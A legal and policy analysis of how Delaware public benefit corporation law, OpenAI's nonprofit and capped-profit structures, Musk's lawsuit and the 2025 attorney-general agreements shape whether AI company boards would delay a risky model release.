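Sections 365(a) and 365(b) name only the board and its directors, so it is unclear whether the balancing duty also applies to a chief executive. Section 362(a) is broader. It requires balance in the management of the company, and officers, who owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, do most of the managing. A court would probably conclude that a PBC's chief executive has the balancing duty too, or must at least carry out the balance the board has struck.

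The argument that the chief executive shares the directors' protection is weaker, because Section 365(b) refers to a director's decision and a judge might decline to extend it to an officer. If so, a chief executive who ordered the 90-day delay alone would have no more protection than one at an ordinary corporation.

The chief executive of a PBC therefore has a stronger reason than the chief executive of an ordinary corporation to ask the board to approve a costly delay. If the directors approve it, section 365(b) covers their votes, including the chief executive's own vote as a director, and the chief executive acts on their instructions. The approval also settles how much weight the company gives to outsiders. A chief executive may be willing to pay 50 cents to prevent $1 of harm when the directors would pay only 10 cents, and at a risk of 0.2% they would disagree about the delay.

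### Who can sue

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys 24,097 shares, about one in every 47,000 sold in the offering. In May 2026, when the company was still private and valued at $965 billion, a plaintiff would have needed 2% of its stock, worth about $19.3 billion. Going public therefore made Anthropic's duty far easier to enforce. OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so its shareholders still need 2% to sue.

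The threshold applies only to suits over balancing. A shareholder with a single share can still sue a PBC's directors for ignoring a safety warning or for breaking the law. A plaintiff who brings a balancing suit as a derivative suit must also meet the usual conditions for one, such as having owned shares when the board made the decision. An activist who bought $2 million of stock after a dangerous release normally could not bring a derivative suit over the decision to release.

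A user injured by a model, or a town that lost power in an AI-assisted cyberattack, cannot sue under the balancing duty. They might sue the company for negligence or under some other law, but they would be seeking compensation for their injury, not enforcing the board's duty to weigh it.

Few shareholders would want to sue on the public's behalf. At a risk of 0.2%, releasing the model makes their shares more valuable on average, so a successful suit would cost them money. An investor who owns the whole market might still want to sue if it expects a catastrophe to damage its other holdings. James McRitchie could not make Meta's directors consider such losses. In a PBC, such an investor could argue that the board had ignored the companies and people that the company's conduct affects. But the directors would win if they had studied those effects and decided to release the model anyway.

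Even a strong case might come too late. The MPower plaintiffs sued on August 6, 2025, and two weeks later Cook refused to expedite the case. He dismissed it on July 29, 2026, almost a year after they filed. A shareholder who wanted to stop a model release would need an emergency order and have to learn about the danger before the public did.

### Entering and leaving the form

Delaware used to require a special shareholder vote for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still required approval from two-thirds of the shares for either change, under section 363. The section also listed appraisal rights, which let dissenting shareholders demand that the company buy their shares at a value set by a court.

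Amendments in 2020 removed the special vote and the appraisal rights. The only restriction left in Section 363 bars nonprofits from merging into a PBC. A company can now become a PBC or stop being one through an ordinary charter amendment, which needs a simple majority of the voting power unless the charter requires more. The same amendments added the rule that owning shares is not a conflict of interest, and extended the 2% threshold from derivative suits to all suits over balancing.

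Making it easier to leave the PBC form encourages companies to adopt it, since investors know they can reverse the decision. Veeva Systems, a software company, went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. But a board and a majority of shareholders who find the balancing duty burdensome can now remove it more easily, much as xAI dropped its similar status in Nevada.

Ordinary investors could not force such a change at Anthropic, because a company organized by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

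### Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must state the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The company need not publish the report or have anyone check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

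Anthropic went further than the statute requires by publishing its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and promising a new one every year. The report assesses the company's progress toward five goals, which it calls pillars, and closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The web page that introduces the report, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, describes the goals as solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practices universal and backing them with law, strengthening democracy, expanding prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits with everyone.

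A 90-day delay could advance some of these goals and set back others. It would serve the goal of preventing powerful AI from causing severe, irreversible harm, but it would postpone whatever the new model might add to prosperity. The democracy goal includes democracies holding the lead in AI, so a director worried about Chinese competitors could cite it against waiting. The list does not rank the goals, so a board could honestly use it to defend either decision.

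In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promises concrete proof of progress and begins with examples of what people have done with Claude. Cybersecurity workers used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office cut the time needed to write its report on an Ebola outbreak from up to a day to under an hour. In Burkina Faso, an aid group's dashboards showed a surge of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

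If these accounts are right, the benefits are considerable, but they came from people using the product, which is also how Anthropic makes money. They don't show what the company would do at a 0.2% risk, when protecting the public means selling less. Section 366 does not require such evidence, so a PBC can comply without disclosing what its safety decisions cost, which precautions it rejected as too expensive, or how much weight its directors gave to outsiders' interests.

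### A license to be cautious, or a label

The best argument for the form is that it removes a legal risk for leaders who already want to be careful. A PBC's directors can safely say that they are serving people other than shareholders, as Henry Ford and the controllers of craigslist did to their legal detriment. The law firm Wachtell Lipton went further, reading *Drakes Landing* to mean that directors "can and must balance" the other interests against shareholders' money (*Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Another law firm, Akerman, advises PBC boards to record that balancing in their minutes, which in practice gives someone at the meeting a reason to ask who could be hurt.

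Anthropic used this freedom openly when it committed 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The company explained that most of its public-benefit work also has commercial value, and that the fund could pay for other things, such as large donations or direct payments to particular groups.

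At the May 2026 valuation, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $48 billion, twelve times the cost of the delay in the example. An ordinary corporation would have trouble defending a gift of that size under the charitable-gift cases. The fund is strong evidence that a PBC can give up money on purpose, but weaker evidence about safety, because a company can give away shares without delaying any model.

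Skeptics point out that nobody outside the company can make it use this freedom. ABC News reported that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly, and wondered whether competition from Chinese models would lead American companies to loosen their safeguards. Other listed PBCs offer little guidance because they are few and much smaller than Anthropic. They include the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, neither of which has had to decide whether to hold back a product that might kill millions of people.

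Anthropic's own filing gives skeptics some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. That position is lawful for a PBC, whose directors may conclude that a delay by one company would mostly hand customers to its rivals.

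*Drakes Landing* supports both sides. It confirmed that PBC directors have more freedom than other directors, even in a sale. But the directors who benefited from that freedom had given two lenders control of the company over the objections of most shareholders, and nobody had to show that students were better off. Freedom from shareholders' demands helps the public only if directors want to use it that way, so who the directors are affects a PBC's caution more than the balancing duty does. OpenAI has also tried to limit its directors' discretion with a stricter charter rule for safety decisions.

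## Nonprofit control and capped profit at OpenAI, 2019 to 2025

Before October 2025, OpenAI's directors ran a charity that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and everyone who invested in the subsidiary agreed in writing that the charity's mission came first. The directors therefore did not have to balance investors' financial interests against the public interest, and they had more legal freedom to lose money for safety than the directors of an ordinary corporation or a standard public benefit corporation. But when they dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, he returned to the job within five days.

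### A business under a charity's control

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. They soon found that donations could not pay for enough computing power. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general.

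In March 2019 the board created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. A general partner manages this kind of business, and limited partners contribute money or work without managing it. The charity controlled the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners. The charity moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the partnership, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit.

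OpenAI (2019) published the main terms. The partnership's first duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, even if investors and employees lost some or all of their stakes. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A 90-day delay that cost investors $4 billion would be such a conflict, so only directors without stakes could vote on it.

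OpenAI warned investors, in a large purple box at the start of their paperwork, that the duty to the mission took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit" and that the business might never make one. It also advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Delaware lets the members of a limited partnership or limited liability company agree to reduce or remove the fiduciary duties that managers would otherwise owe them, although managers must still deal fairly and in good faith under the contract. An ordinary corporation's charter cannot limit these duties as much. The controllers of craigslist lost to eBay partly because eBay had bought shares in a for-profit corporation. By contrast, an OpenAI investor who objected to a safety delay would already have signed an agreement that allowed it.

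### What a charity's directors owe

A charity's directors also owe duties of care and loyalty, but to the charity and its purpose, because a charity has no shareholders. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. The court also held that judges should not second-guess their valid decisions any more than those of a business board.

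OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI's board had faced the 90-day delay at a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, it could have waited and recorded in the minutes that investors would lose $3 billion on average, without arguing that they would eventually benefit. Directors who thought only of humanity would have waited at any risk above 0.04%.

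A director who released the model purely to enrich investors would have breached the duty of loyalty. But the mission gave directors honest reasons to release it. The Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, and a director could believe that losing $4 billion would let a less careful developer take the lead. A court would probably have deferred to the directors whether they released the model or withheld it.

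### Who can take the directors to court

OpenAI's charity is meant to benefit all of humanity. If any beneficiary could sue, the charity might spend its money defending itself, so the law leaves most enforcement to a state attorney general, who acts for the public.

Courts have allowed a few other plaintiffs to sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court allowed a minority of a college's trustees to sue the others. The court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, but it saw practical problems in relying on the attorney general alone. In a 2005 case, a California appeals court let a donor sue UCLA's foundation over an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery. The donor alleged that the university had not appointed anyone who met the gift's conditions.

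Musk's experience shows how narrow these exceptions are. He gave OpenAI about $38 million and sat on its board until February 2018, but the court dismissed the three derivative claims he brought on the charity's behalf. California's attorney general can also let a private person sue in the state's name by granting them relator status. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) records that in April 2025 the attorney general refused this status to Musk and Shivon Zilis, another former director.

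Removing a director through the courts is just as difficult. In a filing in Musk's case, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that California law lets only a fellow director, a sufficient number of the charity's members or the attorney general seek a director's removal. A director who leaves the board therefore loses the power to seek a former colleague's removal.

People without the right to sue can still ask the attorney general to act, as a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations did in April 2025. But an attorney general would have trouble stopping a dangerous release, because they would have to learn about the danger and persuade a judge before the model came out.

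### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, a commitment far more expensive than a 90-day delay. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The 2019 announcement added that OpenAI would merge with such an organization even if investors received reduced payouts or none.

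For the example company, keeping this promise could mean giving up the whole $500 billion, which is 125 times the cost of the delay. Directors of an ordinary corporation could hardly defend that as good for shareholders. OpenAI's directors did not have to, because their duty was to the mission and investors had accepted the risk.

But it would have been hard to force them to do it. A rival had no contract with OpenAI to enforce. An attorney general could have argued that the promise was part of the charity's mission, but the Charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to AGI.

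### How a capped return changes the 90-day delay

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. An investor who put in $1 billion could therefore receive at most $100 billion.

Suppose the $500 billion example company pays its investors first, up to the total of their caps, and gives the rest to a charity. Waiting 90 days still reduces the company's value to $496 billion, and the total of the caps determines how that loss is divided between the investors and the charity.

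| Total of all caps | Investors' loss from waiting | Charity's loss from waiting | Risk above which investors gain by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $4 billion | Nothing | 0.8% |
| $498 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0.4% |
| $100 billion | Nothing | $4 billion | Any risk above zero |

If the caps total $600 billion, investors are entitled to the company's full value and have the same incentives as ordinary shareholders. If the caps total $100 billion, investors receive $100 billion whether or not the company waits, unless a catastrophe destroys it. They would then favor waiting even if the risk of catastrophe were tiny, as long as waiting did not delay their payments.

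The charity would then bear the whole $4 billion cost of the delay. If its directors cared only about its wealth, they would release the model at any risk below 1%, because delay would cost $4 billion to protect a $400 billion stake. Their duty to humanity lowers that threshold to 0.04%. Using $4 billion of the charity's wealth to prevent a catastrophe would serve its purpose, so the delay would be hard to call a failure to protect its assets.

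A cap also makes long shots less attractive to investors. Suppose the caps total $100 billion and a careful strategy would certainly make the company worth that much. A reckless strategy has a 20% chance of making it worth $1 trillion and an 80% chance of leaving it worthless. Ordinary shareholders would prefer the reckless strategy because its expected value is $200 billion. Capped investors would prefer the careful one because they could expect only $20 billion from the reckless one, a 20% chance of $100 billion.

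This effect disappears when the company is far below the cap. If the careful strategy would make the company worth $10 billion and the reckless one had a 20% chance of making it worth $100 billion, both kinds of investor would choose the reckless one because its expected value is $20 billion. A young company with a 100-fold cap is usually in this position.

The cap does not change investors' exposure to losses. They still have limited liability, so while their returns are below the cap, they want to release the model at any risk under 0.8%, as ordinary shareholders do.

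OpenAI's investors could not vote on whether to release a model, so their willingness to take risks mattered mainly when the company needed more money. Like investors, employees held capped stakes, and OpenAI needed them to build its models.

### How the caps changed and disappeared

The 2019 partnership set its total profit cap "north of $250 billion", according to the January 2026 ruling. OpenAI had to reach that amount before the charity received any of the remaining profits. The charity also held a capped stake. OpenAI says the charity received this stake at fair value for the assets it had transferred.

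OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. The ruling lists lower multiples for Microsoft's investments.

| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |

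The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* quotes Altman's remark in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", which fits the figures for that year. But the $60 billion limit was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025 and, if the increases compounded, would pass $120 billion in January 2028. A rising cap delays when an investor stops caring about extra profit, and a company growing by less than 20% a year might never reach the cap.

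By 2025 the structure was making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The company told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their money conditional on restructuring, as SoftBank did with half of its $40 billion.

As early as February 2022, Altman shared plans with Microsoft that included removing the charity from formal control of OpenAI. In May 2025 the company announced that the charity would keep control and the business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC). The conversion in October removed the caps on investors' returns and left the charity with about 26% of the shares.

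The charity gave up some of its claim on an enormous success in return for a share of more modest ones. Suppose the old caps would have totaled $600 billion, with the charity entitled to everything above that. If the business were worth $500 billion, the charity would have received nothing under the old terms, while 26% of the shares would be worth $130 billion. At $2 trillion, the old claim would have been worth $1.4 trillion, compared with $520 billion for the shares. The change also restored investors' financial interest in very large, unlikely gains.

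### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the chairman, who then resigned from the company. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

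The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had the legal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and the charity had no shareholders who could vote them out. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to the business but had no seat on the board, and investors had no contractual right to keep Altman in his job.

Employees could respond by leaving, and Microsoft could offer them jobs. On November 20 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman.

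The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft was credible. California law generally prevents employers from stopping staff who want to work for a competitor, and Microsoft already ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and had wide rights to sell products based on them. Brockman had told Fortune in 2019 that OpenAI could refuse to license a technology if licensing it was contrary to its mission, but by 2023 OpenAI had already granted many of the rights it would have needed to withhold.

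The employees' letter accused the directors of telling managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position was legally defensible, because a charity's directors may close a business that no longer serves the charity's purpose. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft and continued the same research there, closing OpenAI would have done little for safety.

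Altman returned as chief executive on November 22 under an agreement that replaced most of the board. D'Angelo stayed, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left. By leaving, the three lost the standing that California law gives current directors to challenge the rest of the board in court.

Money and loyalty would each have led the employees to sign, and their actual motives are disputed. The 2025 petitioners pointed to the employees' financial stakes. In November 2023, employees expected to be able to sell some of those stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. OpenAI called the accusation outrageous and said employees had acted out of support for Altman and Brockman.

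A similar staff revolt could defeat a safety delay. Suppose the board dismisses a chief executive who refuses to wait 90 days, and there is a 90% chance that the staff will leave and release an equivalent model elsewhere without waiting. The delay then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, so the level of risk at which it benefits society rises from 0.04% to 0.4%. At a risk of 0.2%, the board would give up $4 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion. Even directors who cared only about humanity might then decide against the delay.

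### The directors' reasons

The evidence suggests that the directors dismissed Altman more because they had lost trust in him than because they wanted to slow down a dangerous technology, which many people assumed was their motive. Some of the distrust concerned safety.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that the firm had concluded that the directors acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and by then Altman was running the company again.

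Toner gave a more detailed account on a podcast two months later. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it in advance about the release of ChatGPT. If she was right, the directors had good reason to doubt that they could oversee safety through him, even if they did not want to delay any particular model.

Evidence from Musk's lawsuit supports the account that the directors had lost trust in Altman. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had relied heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He also testified that after the directors dismissed Altman, they discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would have taken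 over OpenAI's leadership.

At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether Murati had accused him of dishonesty. According to The Ringer (2026), Altman would not comment on her exact words, but answered "OK" when the lawyer said this was the essence of what she had said. Murati's accusation helps explain why the directors stopped trusting Altman, though it does not prove that he lied.

The directors could dismiss Altman without proving any of this, but they needed employees to believe them and had given the staff almost no explanation.

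### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024 and later added Microsoft as a defendant. Of his 26 original claims, the most important for OpenAI's mission was breach of a charitable trust. Under California law, such a trust exists if a donor intends to create one, hands over property and specifies a charitable purpose. The recipient must then use the property for that purpose.

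Musk argued that his donations had created a trust. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he said he had donated on two conditions: that OpenAI's technology be open source and that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had been unconditional.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case continued. The plan at that time would have ended the charity's control. The judge called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but Fortune (2025) reported that she would have been inclined to block the plan if she had been sure that a trust existed.

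In January 2026 the judge let the trust claim go to trial. She held that a donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it, and that Musk had not lost this right by giving through intermediaries. She quoted private notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. Brockman wrote that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie".

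Musk had asked for more than $100 billion for himself, but three weeks before the trial he asked for the money to go to the charity instead. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board, undo the October 2025 restructuring and retain authority over any future product release. If the court had granted that last request, a federal judge might have had to decide whether a 90-day delay was consistent with OpenAI's mission. OpenAI objected that no court could manage a company's future decisions in this way.

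Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). He still claimed that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves from his donations, and that Microsoft had helped them breach the trust.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. The Ringer reported time limits of two and three years for the two main claims, while Fortune (2026) mentioned only a three-year limit. Musk sued in August 2024, so the two-year limit reaches back to August 2022 and the three-year limit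 to August 2021.

Musk testified that he realized only gradually what OpenAI was doing, and that the last stage of this realization began around 2022, but the documents made this hard to believe. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit partnership in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk wrote publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

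Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to The Decoder (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this jury's finding. If Musk won an appeal on the time limits, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had breached a trust.

### What the jury left undecided

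OpenAI won the case without a ruling on whether it had kept to its mission. The verdict form put the time limits first, so the jurors never reached Musk's accusations. His lawyer Steven Molo told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". The jury did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether the 2019 partnership was consistent with the charity's purpose, or whether Altman and Brockman had put their own interests first.

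A victory for Musk might not have made OpenAI more cautious either. A duty to remain a nonprofit would have limited who could profit from a model, without setting a safety standard for its release. A duty to make the technology open source could have increased the danger, since a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

The January ruling may be more useful to future donors than the verdict. It does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a donor could give money to an AI charity on the written condition that the charity test every model for 90 days, and could sue if the charity broke that condition, as long as the donor did so promptly.

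The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the charity's mission even if no donor had attached conditions to a gift. After reviewing OpenAI's restructuring for more than a year, they obtained written commitments in October 2025 about who would make its safety decisions and whose interests those people could consider.

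## OpenAI since October 2025: safety decisions without regard to shareholders

OpenAI Group's charter forbids its directors to consider what a decision will cost shareholders when they decide safety or security questions. On other questions, they have the ordinary balancing duty of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has a committee that can stop a release. Under these rules, a board facing the 90-day delay at a 0.2% risk of catastrophe should usually wait. But OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it treats as safety decisions, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise.

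### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had started a review two months earlier. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed it to do so.

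In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's revised plan. Their terms (the "restructuring agreements") appear in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) and in Delaware's Statement of No Objection, which contains nearly the same commitments.

The nonprofit's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The two organizations share the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only that mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

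The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The agreements call for a contract giving the SSC the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require precautions and halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

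Since the restructuring, OpenAI's mission comes first only in decisions about safety and security, rather than in every business decision as before. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the original plan, called the end of exclusive nonprofit control over AGI a "poignant loss" in the 80,000 Hours interview *OpenAI*. But he thought the attorneys general had won major concessions.

### The 90-day delay when shareholders' money does not count

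OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, the same as the example company. Under the mission-only rule, its directors ignore the $4 billion the delay would cost shareholders and count only the harm it would do to humanity, for example by postponing the model's benefits.

Call that public cost *c*, in billions of dollars. Releasing the model at once exposes people other than shareholders to an average loss of *p* × $9,500 billion, so the directors should wait when

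*p* > *c* / 9,500.

| Cost of the delay to the public | Risk above which mission-only directors would wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any risk above zero |
| $1 billion | 0.01% |
| $4 billion | 0.04% |
| $19 billion | 0.2% |
| $95 billion | 1% |

If the model has a 0.2% risk of causing a catastrophe, directors may release it only if they believe that waiting would do the world at least $19 billion of harm. A director could sincerely believe this if they expected the delay to raise the chance of a rival causing the same catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. That increase would do the public $19 billion of harm on average, which would cancel the benefit of waiting.

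Directors might also count some of the lost revenue as a loss to the mission, because OpenAI needs money for research, including safety research. The rule bars directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests, but it does not clearly bar them from considering what the company can afford. Even if they counted the whole $4 billion this way, they would still wait at any risk above about 0.04%. The text therefore favors delay across almost the whole range in which profit and safety conflict, unless the directors think waiting is dangerous for the public.

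The nonprofit has financial interests of its own. It owns 26% of the shares, so it would bear about $1 billion of the cost of the delay. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and former OpenAI employees that opposed the original plan, warned in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant could lead the nonprofit to favor speed and bias the SSC's decisions about releases.

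### Who can insist on waiting, and who can enforce the rule

Under OpenAI's safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose the group recommends 90 more days of testing. If Sam Altman, the chief executive, agrees to wait, the PBC's board can overrule him only for reasons that serve the mission, and the SSC could still block the release. If Altman wants to release the model without waiting, the SSC can require the tests. The agreements do not let the SSC order a release, so it can only delay or block one.

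Shareholders who object to a delay can do little about it. According to Not For Private Gain, the charter lets holders of two-thirds of the shares remove PBC directors, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Only the nonprofit can appoint replacements. As long as the nonprofit holds 26% of the shares, removing a director without its support would take about 90% of the remaining shares.

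The nonprofit's board has far more influence over the result. It can vote to remove directors of the public benefit corporation, and it could probably also replace the members of the Safety and Security Committee, since boards ordinarily choose the members of their own committees. The memorandum requires the board to warn California's attorney general of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership.

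If the PBC released the model over the SSC's objection, the nonprofit could sue to enforce its contract. If the SSC gave way to commercial pressure, the attorneys general would be responsible for enforcement. Jennings said in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* that she would sue if she had to. A dispute over the California memorandum would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

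OpenAI now gives the attorneys general regular information, but not necessarily about releases. The company's senior managers must be available to meet the California Attorney General every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a cut in its Class N rights. It does not have to give notice of a new model, so if the SSC wrongly approved an immediate release just after a quarterly meeting, the attorneys general might first learn of it from the product announcement. The memorandum sets no fine for breaking its terms.

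### What counts as a safety issue

The California memorandum counts everything the SSC decides as "safety and security issues" but does not otherwise define the term. The nonprofit's board described the committee's authority in a September 2024 resolution. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI has published neither that resolution nor the contract that is supposed to contain the approval right.

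A vote on whether to release a possibly dangerous model is clearly a safety decision. Many decisions made before that vote also affect safety, and OpenAI could reasonably classify them as safety decisions or not.

| Decision | Reason to consider only the mission | Reason to balance all interests |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a financing contract with a revenue deadline | It makes a later delay more expensive | It is ordinary fundraising |
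| Cutting the safety team's budget | Fewer people look for dangers | Managers set every team's budget |
| Selling models to the military | Misuse could kill people | It is a contract with a customer |
| Dismissing a chief executive who wants to wait | The model comes out sooner | Boards appoint and dismiss executives for many reasons |

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC had reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. In 2025, the group had also regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, which can affect safety requirements for the whole industry.

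How the board classifies the delay can determine whether it releases the model or waits. If managers present the 90-day delay as a question of product timing, a director who would give up only 10 cents of shareholders' money to prevent $1 of harm to outsiders could lawfully vote to release the model at a risk of 0.2%. If the board treats the delay as a safety issue, the same director must vote to wait unless waiting would cost the public $19 billion or more.

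The mission also leaves directors to decide how much safety is worth to humanity compared with getting the technology earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and had removed the last references to safety from the 2025 form. Changing a tax form does not change a charity's legal purpose, which is in its certificate of incorporation. The memorandum kept that purpose, and the Delaware Department of Justice described it as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

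### Whether a charter can displace the balancing duty

Section 365(a) requires a PBC's board to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests, but OpenAI's charter bars the board from considering them in safety decisions. Delaware's courts have not settled whether this clause conflicts with the statute. If it does, the clause is invalid, because a charter cannot override a mandatory statutory rule.

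A shareholder challenging the clause could argue that a director who gives shareholders no weight fails to balance interests, just as one who ignored the public would. Section 365(c) lets a charter change the rule on when a failure to balance counts as bad faith, but section 365(a) has no similar provision. The restructuring agreements describe the clause as consistent with section 141(a), which lets a charter limit the board's powers. But under section 361, the PBC rules override the rest of the corporation statute, including section 141(a).

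The shareholder could also use Vice Chancellor Cook's reasoning in *Drakes Landing*. He held that a duty to get the highest price in a sale conflicts with the duty to balance, and a duty to disregard shareholders' money altogether would seem to conflict with it too.

OpenAI could reply that section 365(a) concerns the management of the company's business as a whole. Its directors consider shareholders' financial interests when they set prices or build data centers, and set them aside only in safety decisions. The statute does not assign weights to the different interests, so a charter that fixes the weights in advance for safety decisions could be one way to balance them. Investors also accepted this charter when they took their shares.

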